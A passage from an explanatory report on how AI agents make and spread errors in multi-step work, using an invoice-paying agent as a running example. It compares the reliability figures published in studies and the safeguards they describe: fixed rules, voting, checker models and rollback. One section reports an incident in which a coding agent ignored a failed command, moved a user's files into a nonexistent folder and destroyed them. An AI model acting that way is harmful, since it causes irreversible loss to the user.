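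Self-conditioning may also happen in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that the failure resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). They acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct in such tasks is subjective.

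*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) found that the hazard rose for only one part of the work. Qwen3-8B, running without reasoning, processed a ledger of 400 records, and for each record it had to update a counter, add two numbers and flag any code that had already appeared. Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong, and the error rate for processing the current record stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step. But the hazard for recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

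The hazard seems to have risen because the later steps were harder, rather than because of self-conditioning. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, although this left just five late errors on each of the two machines used. A code could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run, and the model missed many of those repeats. It also flagged new codes as duplicates once in the first half and 39 times in the second. It got no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. An invoice agent that relies on its own context to spot duplicate invoices could have the same trouble, but searching the payment records would not get harder in this way.

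The hazard also depended on what else was in the text. When Serval inserted irrelevant material before each step, the counter went wrong in all 20 runs. Runs of the same kind of task also varied widely. With the larger Qwen3-32B, 5 of 20 runs failed within 25 steps and 6 completed all 400 without an error. The statistical evidence for this pattern is weak, but if it is real, averaging over runs would make the hazard appear to decline, just as averaging over tasks does.

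### METR's 50% and 80% horizons

The most recent agent on METR's plot is Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Because the 50% horizon is only a lower limit, it can't give a reliable ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, so slightly older agents are the best guide to that ratio.

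The table uses METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the other models, the 50% horizons and curve slopes come from Zhao's fits to the TH1.1 data, and the 80% horizons follow from those values. Zhao's fits may differ from METR's official estimates.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 218 min | 55 min | 0.25 |
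| GPT-5 | 241 min | 42 min | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 min | 52 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 465 min | 63 min | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 664 min | 68 min | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,029 min | 129 min | 0.13 |

The ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are all below the 0.32 that a constant failure rate predicts. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is three times as long as Gemini 3 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is only about a quarter longer. A company that chose between them on the 50% figure would expect a much bigger improvement at 80% reliability than it would get.

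The differences between agents may be partly noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's usual method, which gives each agent's curve its own slope, with a version that uses one slope for all. The shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures, and it implies the same ratio for every agent. The 80% horizon also depends on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to the average over all tasks. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the two definitions gave 80% horizons that differed by about a factor of ten.

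### Predicting 99% success

If the failure rate is constant, the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 51 seconds for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other curves produce very different estimates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only one-twentieth as long as METR's.

The choice of curve matters a lot for Claude Opus 4.6, for example. All three curves below have a 50% horizon of 664 minutes, and the last two also match the 80% horizon of 68 minutes.

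| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failure rate on a five-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 214 min | 9.6 min | 0.5% |
| METR's curve | 68 min | 20 seconds | 4.9% |
| Weibull | 68 min | 8 seconds | 6.0% |

Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to pay an invoice and every failed run loses the whole payment. If we again accept an average loss of $20 per payment, payments above about $3,800 would need approval under a constant hazard, compared with $410 under METR's curve and $340 under the Weibull.

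The constant hazard is the least credible of the three here, because it misses the 80% horizon by a factor of three. But the other two are also extrapolated from software tasks, and neither shows how often the agent would fail on this company's invoices. The company would have to count those failures itself over many invoices, since an agent that fails once in 200 makes only about five errors in 1,000.

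## How does one wrong step corrupt the steps after it?

Much of the damage from a wrong step comes from later steps that the agent carries out correctly on wrong information, such as a payment to a misread account number. An error rate does not count these later steps as wrong.

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) defines this pattern as a "cascading hallucination": one step produces a false statement, and the next step uses it as if it were true and produces another false statement that follows from it. A checker that compares each step only with the one before will find nothing wrong. Mishra concludes that step-by-step checking can't catch these errors, but that's true only if the checker looks back just one step. Comparing step 4 with the original invoice could still reveal the wrong number.

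### Routes an error can take

An agent can mistake a tool's failure for a valid result. Suppose the supplier database times out and the tool returns an empty list, as it also does when a supplier doesn't exist. The agent concludes that the supplier is new and creates a second record for it. A later search for duplicate payments may cover only one of the two records.

A false premise can also sit in the agent's memory until a later step uses it. It may come from a false document the agent retrieved at the start, or from data someone manipulated. If the agent saves notes for future runs, one wrong note about a supplier can affect every later invoice from that supplier. Unlike self-conditioning, a false premise does harm even if the model's accuracy never drops.

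Wrong identifiers are hard to notice. A clerk might notice a wrong company name, but a wrong supplier number, such as 4471, looks like any other number. Once the agent has turned the name into a number, it uses that number in every later call, and the software accepts it because the record exists. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on ag| failures and sorted the failures into six groups, including errors in calling tools and filling in their parameters.

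Sometimes an agent draws the wrong conclusion from correct information. A pro forma invoice is a preliminary bill, often sent before the goods. An agent that reads one as a final demand will plan a payment, and that plan then determines which searches it makes. The agent may never check whether the goods have arrived, because the plan doesn't require it.

A summary can make a guess look like a fact by leaving out the doubt. An agent might note that an account number is "probably 5580, but the scan is blurred", then shorten the note to "account 5580" when its context fills up or it passes the work on. Mishra calls this a confidence inflation cascade.

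### One misread name

Suppose the $12,000 invoice comes from Marlow Packaging, and the company also buys from Harlow Packaging. Both names and all the figures are invented.

| Step | What the agent does | Why it looks right |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Reads "Harlow" instead of "Marlow" | Harlow is a real supplier |
| 2. Match it to an order | Finds an open Harlow order for $12,400 | The amounts are close |
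| 3. Look up the supplier | Gets Harlow's record, number 4471 | The record is genuine |
| 4. Update the bank details | Puts Marlow's new account on Harlow's record | The invoice mentions a change of bank |
| 5. Pay | Sends $12,000 to the account on record 4471 | The account matches the invoice |
| 6. Confirm | Emails Harlow | The address comes from the record |

Marlow receives the money it is owed, so it has no reason to complain. The only outward sign of the error is an email thanking Harlow for an invoice it never sent. A month later, Harlow sends a genuine invoice for $30,000, and the agent pays it into Marlow's account, though it makes no new mistakes in that run.

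The best chance to catch the error was at step 2, because the $400 difference is evidence of a mistake in step 1. Suppose the agent misreads the supplier's name on 1% of invoices, and the order and invoice amounts differ on 60% of those but on only 5% of the ones it reads correctly. When the amounts differ, the chance that the agent misread the name is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0495), or about 11%, compared with about 0.4% when they match.

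If a misread name eventually costs the company the amount of the invoice, and the company accepts an expected loss of $20 per payment, an approval threshold based on the 1% average would be $2,000. The threshold should instead be about $185 when the amounts differ and about $4,700 when they agree.

### A folder that didn't exist

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer. By his own account, he asked it to move the contents of his working folder into a new folder. The command to create the new folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked.

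Gupta thinks the command to create a new folder failed. The agent then moved his files to the nonexistent folder, and Windows treated the folder's name as a new name for each file, so each file replaced the one before it. When Gupta couldn't find the folder, the agent searched for it, failed to recover the files and admitted that it had lost them. Gupta inferred the exact mechanism afterwards from the commands and the missing folder.

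On this account, the agent made its mistake at a harmless step and did the damage at the next one. The move would have been safe if the folder had existed. A user who saw only the request to create a folder would have had no reason to refuse it, and one who saw only the move request would have needed to know that the folder didn't exist. Listing the folders between the two commands would have shown that it was missing.

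### Hand-offs between agents

A company might split the invoice work among several agents, with one reading invoices, another matching them to orders and a third paying. The paying agent then receives a message about the invoice and may never see the scan, so any caveat the first agent leaves out is lost to it.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and, after each message, measured the share of agents that had adopted it. When the agents worked in sequence, the share rose step by step. In the paper's model, an agent is also more likely to adopt a claim it hears repeatedly. For example, if each message has an independent 30% chance of convincing an agent, two messages together have a 51% chance. The first agent had little reason to doubt its own instructions, so the experiment is better evidence of how an error spreads than of how often an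 agent would accept an ordinary mistake.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known figures on errors in teams of agents. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an agent called the orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In decentralised teams, the agents debated with each other. Hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

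Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" factor, an estimate based on the text in the agents' logs of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. It can't mean that independent teams failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because the single agent already failed 53.4% of tasks.

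| Arrangement | Tasks failed | Failures relative to a single agent | Trace-level factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 53.4% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 63.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 52.3% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 53.7% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 54.8% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The third column follows from the paper's average success rates. Kim and colleagues themselves put the ratio of task failures at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level factor had no significant effect on performance after they controlled for other measures of coordination.

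*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often a team of independent agents can fail. If n agents each handle a separate part of a task, and the task fails when any part is wrong, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent handling one part. For example, three agents that are each wrong 2% of the time produce a wrong result 5.9% of the time, just under three times as often. A company setting a payment threshold should use failure rates like these, not the 17.2 figure.

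### When later agents correct errors

Teams that check each other's work can remove errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single-agent baseline, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where the structured figures were easier to verify. Independent teams made 4.6% more. Centralised teams were especially good at keeping track of earlier facts, leaving out needed context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for the baseline. Hybrid teams, however, accumulated more numerical errors than the baseline because rounding errors passed from one agent to the next.

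Centralised teams made fewer factual errors but did not complete more tasks overall. On financial analysis, their success rate was 63.1%, against 34.9% for a single agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each action depended on the last, it was 28.2%, against 56.8%. Kim and colleagues allowed teams and single agents the same total amount of text, and on the planning task the teams used much of theirs on messages. On common business tasks, probably the closest match to paying invoices, the centralised teams succeeded 62.1% of the time, against 62.9% for a single agent.

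Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, followed individual claims as they passed through chains of two or three agents. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote its own. An automatic score for unsupported claims, from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third. They sorted what happened to claims between one agent and the next:

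| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| False, but weakened | 19.4% |
| False, and kept | 21.3% |
| False, and made worse | 7.3% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| True, but spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.8% |
| Changed in meaning | 1.6% |

Agents corrected errors much more often than they amplified them, but part of the improvement came from deleting claims. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over the three-agent chain. For an invoice agent, a deleted claim could be the warning that nobody has confirmed the new account.

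The fall in the score between the first and third agents could simply reflect the change of model, because the paper's averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. A separate test of all six orders helps to distinguish the effect of the model from the effect of seeing earlier answers. Chains that ended with LLaMA finished at 0.263 to 0.271, and those that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 to 0.338. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first, so it seems to have benefited from the earlier answers. The fall is probably due partly to this benefit and partly to the change of model.

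More capable models may not be better at correcting earlier agents' errors. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models reached near-total agreement and corrected almost nothing, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that larger models write more persuasive justifications, which makes the next agent more likely to defer. Jamshidi and colleagues mixed models from three developers, which might have helped their later agents disagree.

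### Predicting how far an error will spread

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict how an error will spread through a team of agents from measurements of each agent. Their method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), runs the same question twice, once normally and once with a planted error such as a changed date. Another language model compares the two runs at every agent's input and output and scores the difference from 0 to 1 on each of four kinds of error: factual errors, hallucinations, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance to the task.

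From many such pairs, Yu and colleagues estimate two matrices for each agent. Matrix A describes how changes in the original material and in other agents' messages alter what this agent receives. Matrix M describes how a change in what it receives alters what it produces. If f lists the changes in everything that feeds into the agent, then

change in input = A × f

change in output = M × change in input

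This method predicts the effect of a new error by measuring the change only where the error enters, then applying the matrices agent by agent in workflow order. The error's effect along one path is the product of that path's matrices, and its total effect is the sum over all paths.

Suppose the invoice company has a reader, a checker and a payer, and a single invented number replaces each matrix. The reader passes on 90% of any change, the checker 50% and the payer 100%. An error of size 1 then reaches the payment with size 0.45. Now suppose the payer also sees the reader's output directly, and weights it 40% and the checker's output 60%. The error then reaches the payment with size 0.63, because part of it bypasses the checker.

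Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models, mostly on questions whose answers require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the test conditions by how much the final output changed and compared that ranking with the one REPA predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means identical rankings. A regression that predicted the change in the final output directly from the planted error, without using the steps between, had a correlation of 0.47.

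REPA predicted the size of the change only slightly better than the direct regression did, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. It could therefore help a company choose between two ways of arranging its agents, but the company couldn't use it to estimate how much money an error would cost. This is because the scores measure how much the content changes, and a large change in wording can leave the answer correct.

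In the same experiments, the loss of accuracy depended heavily on how many agents saw the false input. When Yu and colleagues gave the same factual error to every agent that received the shared input, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they gave it to only one agent. Three agents that all read the same forged invoice are therefore a weak safeguard. An agent that looks up the supplier's details elsewhere is more likely to notice the forgery.

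REPA can also suggest which agent to repair. For each agent, it subtracts the part of the drop in performance that is explained by the agents feeding into it. The agent with the largest remaining drop is the likely source. Yu and colleagues disabled agents in six workflows and let each repair method restore one agent's original instructions. Accuracy was 0.17 with the faults, 0.31 after the repair that REPA chose and 0.32 in the intact system. In another test, giving retrieved evidence to one agent chosen with REPA raised accuracy by an average of 19 points over no retrieval and increased the amount of text by 16%.

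These faults were much easier to spot than a misread name. A disabled agent returned a placeholder instead of an answer, and the repair method could compare the faulty run with a fault-free run of the same task. A company processing an invoice rarely has a correct run of that invoice to compare against. The study also left out workflows that use tools. In the main prediction test, the scoring model received information about the planted error, with instructions not to treat it as evidence. That information could have made the model's measurements look more orderly than they otherwise would.

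### Finding the root cause in a log

After a failure, the company has to work out which step caused it, and that may not be the first mistake in the log. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) note in *TRAJDEBUG* that failed runs often contain several errors, some of which the agent repairs and some of which are harmless. They therefore trace each error forward to see whether the agent fixed it and whether it affected the outcome.

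Blaming the last mistake is also often wrong. *AgentTrace* (2026) tested whether a language model could read logs and identify the earliest step that led to the failure. In 47.4% of its wrong answers, the model picked the step where the error became visible. For a misdirected payment, that would mean blaming step 5. AgentTrace's own method, which traces causes backwards through a graph of the run, ranked the right step first in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of work.

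*Error Trace Regression* scores how unusual each step is compared with successful runs, then uses the score and the step's position to estimate the probability that the run is already heading for failure. On the ALFWorld, WebShop and GAIA benchmarks, it identified root-cause steps with a sensitivity of 0.81. A method based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own text reached 0.47, and one that used only the final outcome reached 0.23.

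Sensitivity is the share of true root causes that a method finds, and it doesn't account for steps that the method flags wrongly. A method like this might also miss the root cause in the invoice example, since reading "Harlow" looks like a normal step. The mismatch between $12,000 and $12,400 would stand out more, so the method might flag step 2 instead.

Results on longer runs are much worse. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs in which people had marked the earliest decisive mistake. Half of these mistakes came at least 48 steps before the end. The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and the paper's new method found it in 24.1%. The new method correctly named the responsible role, such as the planner, in 51.1% of runs. Different tasks and measures explain part of the gap between these results and the 0.81, but a company with long logs should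 expect results closer to the lower figures.

A company may also want to know which ability the agent lacked. In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They sorted the failures into problems with planning and acting, monitoring the work, and judging the outcome. Some patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families. This classification can suggest what to improve, such as how the agent keeps track of the current state, but it doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

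These methods work on the log of a failed run, which would seriously limit them in the Marlow case. When Harlow complains about its missing $30,000, the company will look at the run that paid Harlow's invoice and find no error in it. The mistake is in the log of a run from a month earlier, which the company recorded as a success. To find it, someone would have to check when the account on record 4471 last changed and which run changed it.

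## Which checks stop an error before it takes effect?

A rule that holds any invoice whose amount differs from its purchase order could have stopped the Marlow payment. The company can build that rule into its payment software, where it works regardless of which supplier the agent has identified. Other automatic checks repeat a step and compare the answers, or have a second model review the first model's work. Drafts and rollbacks reduce the harm from each error but not the error rate.

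### Fixed rules outside the model

| Rule in the payment software | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The purchase order exists | Invoices for things nobody ordered | An invoice matched to another supplier's order |
| The amount equals the order | Many misread names and amounts | A wrong match with the same amount |
| The account is on an approved list | Payments to a forger's new account | A wrong account that is already on the list |
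| The invoice number is unpaid | Most double payments | A duplicate filed under a second record for the same supplier |

Rules like these need almost no computing power and always give the same result for the same input. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent whose orders all pass through ordinary code that caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day. The value caps never block an order that closes an options position, because closing one reduces risk. For the same reason, the invoice company shouldn't let a payment limit block a cancellation.

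*VReAct* (2026) points out that a fixed rule passes any error the rule doesn't cover. Making the rule stricter produces false alarms. In the Marlow example, which uses invented figures, the agent misreads 100 names in 10,000 invoices. The amounts differ on 60 of those and on 495 of the invoices it reads correctly. An exact-match rule holds 555 invoices to catch 60 errors, and it misses the other 40. If the company allows a 5% difference to reduce false alarms, the Marlow invoice goes through, because $12,000 is within 5% of $12,400.

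Several rules can also fail together if they read the same data. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the number of checks doesn't show how independent they are. If the agent puts a wrong account on a supplier's record, every rule that compares the payment with that record will pass the payment. The approved list is useful only if the agent can't edit it.

The facts may also change between the check and the payment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares two safeguards. One blocks the action if anything in the record has changed since the agent read it, so correcting a supplier's phone number would stop a valid payment. At the moment of writing, the other rechecks only the facts that make the action safe, which for a payment would include the account number and whether the invoice is still unpaid.

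### Repeated attempts and voting

Suppose the agent misreads an account number 2% of the time, and the company has it read each invoice three times and takes the majority answer. If errors are independent, and wrong attempts always agree with each other (the worst case), the majority is wrong when two or three attempts are wrong:

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%

With five attempts, at least three must be wrong:

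10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² + 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 + 0.02⁵ = 0.008%

Now suppose that half of the errors come from scans so blurred that every attempt reads the same wrong number. Voting can't fix those.

| Attempts | Error rate, all errors independent | Error rate, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.03% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.00% |

If the company accepts an expected loss of $20 per payment, it could set the approval threshold at about $17,000 if the three attempts are independent, but at only about $1,900 if half the errors are shared. Voting also doesn't protect against a forged invoice.

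The most impressive result for voting is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MAKER, used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER got all of them right.

MAKER made a fresh call to the model for each move and showed it only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It then collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. If each attempt is right with probability p and the vote needs a lead of k, the chance of choosing the right answer is at least

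pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a lead of three, the formula gives about one wrong move in a billion.

The error-free run was measured, but the paper's claim that the method scales far beyond a million steps is projected from the formula. The task was also unusually well suited to voting, because the prompt supplied the strategy and every move had one right answer that followed from the information given to the model. Even so, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Paying an invoice takes fewer steps, but the invoice may not contain the information needed to pay it correctly.

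Patel and colleagues claim an error rate closer to what the invoice company needs. They report 3.4 errors per million actions for their Six Sigma Agent, which has several models vote on each action in tasks such as reconciling invoices. However, according to an appendix, they calculated this figure from the formula for independent votes, with 13 attempts and a 5% error rate. With those inputs, the formula gives about 1 error per million. Confirming a rate of 3.4 per million by experiment would take nearly 900,000 actions without an error.

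The paper also puts the correlation between errors of different model families at 0.08, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. At that correlation, its formula for correlated errors gives an error rate of up to 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. The paper claims the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this seems to be an algebra mistake, since its expression equals one minus the tolerable correlation. For 13 attempts, the correct limit on the correlation is about 0.00005.

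The tasks in the study had only six to eight actions each. In one, five agents checked a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract. One added up a column incorrectly, and the others outvoted it. Voting works well on mistakes like this, which the other agents are unlikely to repeat.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers removes less of the shared error than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

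k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation. Nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and at that correlation no number of models could be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% predicted for independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of items.

These sentences were often ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so the models may share a reasonable reading rather than a mistake. But the pattern also appears on questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%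 of the questions. Using better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

Errors on simple reading tasks could be much less correlated. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. The invoice company could run the same test on invoices whose correct details it knows. At a 2% error rate, both attempts would be wrong on about 4 invoices in 10,000 if errors were independent, and on about 100 if half the errors were shared.

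### A second model as checker

A checking model reviews a proposed answer and accepts or rejects it. Suppose 2% of proposed payments are wrong, and the checker rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 payments, it rejects 610, of which 490 are right. It accepts 9,390, of which 80 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% of proposed payments to 0.85% of accepted ones.

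*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much checking improved results for 37 models on nine benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family, and least when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Self-checking may have helped little partly because some models already check their work as they go, leaving fewer errors for a second pass to find. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers.

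*Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept wrong answers they had produced themselves. This held even after the study hid who had written each answer and adjusted for each checker's general tendency to accept answers.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing that Claude Opus 4.6 had probably produced. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

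A cheap checker may miss errors while appearing to work well. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on finding errors in the steps of difficult mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything as correct and couldn't identify the errors of stronger models. A company that used such a checker would see few false alarms and might conclude that its agent was doing well. It could test the checker by planting errors, such as wrong invoices, and seeing whether the checker rejects any.

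Missing steps are especially hard to detect. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that both models and people detected omissions in a chain of reasoning less often than contradictions or invented facts. In the invoice run, the missing step might be a call to the supplier about its new bank account. A fixed rule handles this better, because the payment software can refuse to use a new account until someone has recorded the call.

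### Drafts, staged changes and rollback

Some safeguards limit the harm without making the agent more accurate. The agent can save a payment as a draft for another system to release, or do a dry run, in which the software shows what an action would do without doing it. A change can also take effect in stages. For example, the company could send $1 to a new account and pay the rest only after the supplier confirms receiving it. If the account is wrong, the company loses $1 instead of $12,000.

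Being able to cancel a payment has a similar effect. At a 2% error rate, the expected loss on a $1,000 payment is $20. If the agent's error rate stays the same but the company finds and cancels 70% of the wrong payments before the bank sends them at 5 p.m., the expected loss falls to $6, and the threshold could rise to about $3,300.

Rollback reverses actions that have already taken effect. Most rollback designs for agents use the saga, a database technique from 1987. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), a saga divides a long transaction into smaller ones and pairs each with a compensating action that can undo its effects. If a later part fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed parts. For the invoice agent, only the change of bank details has a compensating action that is sure to work.

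*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this technique to teams of agents and stores each action's inputs and outputs so that the action can be reversed many steps later. According to *Robust Agent Compensation*, SagaLLM prompts a language model for parts of this process, so the repair can go wrong in the same ways as the original action.

An agent's state is much easier to restore than the outside world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that one can always roll back an agent's context by deleting the later text. But if the deleted text includes the record of a payment, the money is still gone and the agent may pay again. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore classifies actions in advance by whether a compensating action exists, and requires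 explicit authorisation when none does.

### Where in the chain to check

Checking every step can cost a lot for little benefit. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks on its own and 76.0% when a checker chose among five proposed actions at every step. The runs with the checker cost 2.32 times as much, even though they were shorter.

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in more than 100 workflows to find out which steps matter most. Faults in the last step did the most damage to the final answer, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle steps did the least, because later steps often corrected them. Their system therefore gives priority to checking the last step, then the first, then as many middle steps as the budget allows.

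This order may not suit the invoice agent. The experiments used small models and measured whether the final answer was right, not the consequences of a mistake. Changing a supplier's bank details is a middle step, but it affects every later payment to that supplier. Sherlock also saves time by running later steps while a check is in progress, and it discards their results if the check fails. This works for calculations but not for payments, which a company can't discard.

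To compare positions, suppose the company pays 10,000 invoices of $2,000 each and loses the full amount of any wrong payment. The amount is wrong on 100 invoices. Another 500 involve a change of bank details, and 20 of those changes are wrong.

Each check costs $1 and normally catches 90% of errors, but a check before payment catches only 10% of wrong accounts, because by then the wrong account matches the supplier's record. Checks that look for the same error miss the same cases.

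| Where the company checks | Cost of checks | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| After a change of bank details | $500 | $204,000 | $204,500 |
| Before payment | $10,000 | $56,000 | $66,000 |
| At both points | $10,500 | $24,000 | $34,500 |
| After each of steps 1 to 4, and before payment | $40,500 | $24,000 | $64,500 |

The check before payment prevents the most loss. Adding the check on bank details costs $500 more and saves another $32,000, because it runs on few invoices and compares the old and new accounts while the difference is still visible. Checking the first three steps as well costs another $30,000, more than the company could save even if those checks caught every remaining error. Fixed rules, however, cost so little that the company can run them after every step.

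The company should therefore check before the first effect it can't undo, and earlier wherever an error would be harder to see later. Waiting until just before the payment also gives the agent the most time to repair its own mistakes. Two recent designs place their checks similarly. *Think Before You Act* (2026) checks an agent's proposals only when it is about to change something or hand over the task. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) checks the remembered facts behind an action just before the agent commits to it.

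The table counts only the first payment to each wrong account, so it understates the value of the earlier check. In the Marlow case, the wrong account stayed on Harlow's record and, a month later, cost the company $30,000. A check just after the change also leaves a short gap in which another run could pay the new account. The company can close that gap by using the old details until the new ones pass the check.

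## How are actions sorted by money, data and outside effects?

A dollar threshold misses some of the harm an agent can do, so the company needs to sort actions by how much money is at stake, what data the agent uses, and whom the action affects outside the company.

### Money

A limit on each payment is the easiest rule to write, but it doesn't restrict the total an agent spends or whom it pays. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a specification for purchases that AI agents make on a user's behalf. If the user won't be there to approve a purchase, they sign a mandate in advance, a digital document that limits what the agent may do. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the available limits, which include a range for each payment, a total budget, how often and how many times the agent may pay, which payees and payment methods it may use, and the dates between which it may pay.

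The payee can matter more than the amount. Suppose 5% of payments to new accounts are wrong, compared with 0.2% of payments to accounts the company has paid before. A $400 payment to a new account then has an expected loss of $20, the same as a $10,000 payment to a known one. A single dollar limit would be too high for new accounts or too low for known ones.

An agent can also commit the company to spending without paying anything yet. If it signs a three-year contract at $1,000 a month, the first payment is small, but the company may owe $36,000. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives contracts and sales as examples of actions that are hard to reverse because they create obligations. Dakota, which sells payment software for agents, deducts scheduled payments from an agent's budget before they go out.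 A payment due next month counts against next month's budget.

### Data

To sort actions by data, the company needs to know how sensitive the data is, how many records the agent reads, and where the data goes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses three classes of sensitivity: public, internal or confidential, and regulated or "crown-jewel" data. It sets no threshold for the number of records. Reading one supplier's bank details to pay one invoice is routine, but reading the details of 2,000 suppliers isn't, even though the data is in the same class.

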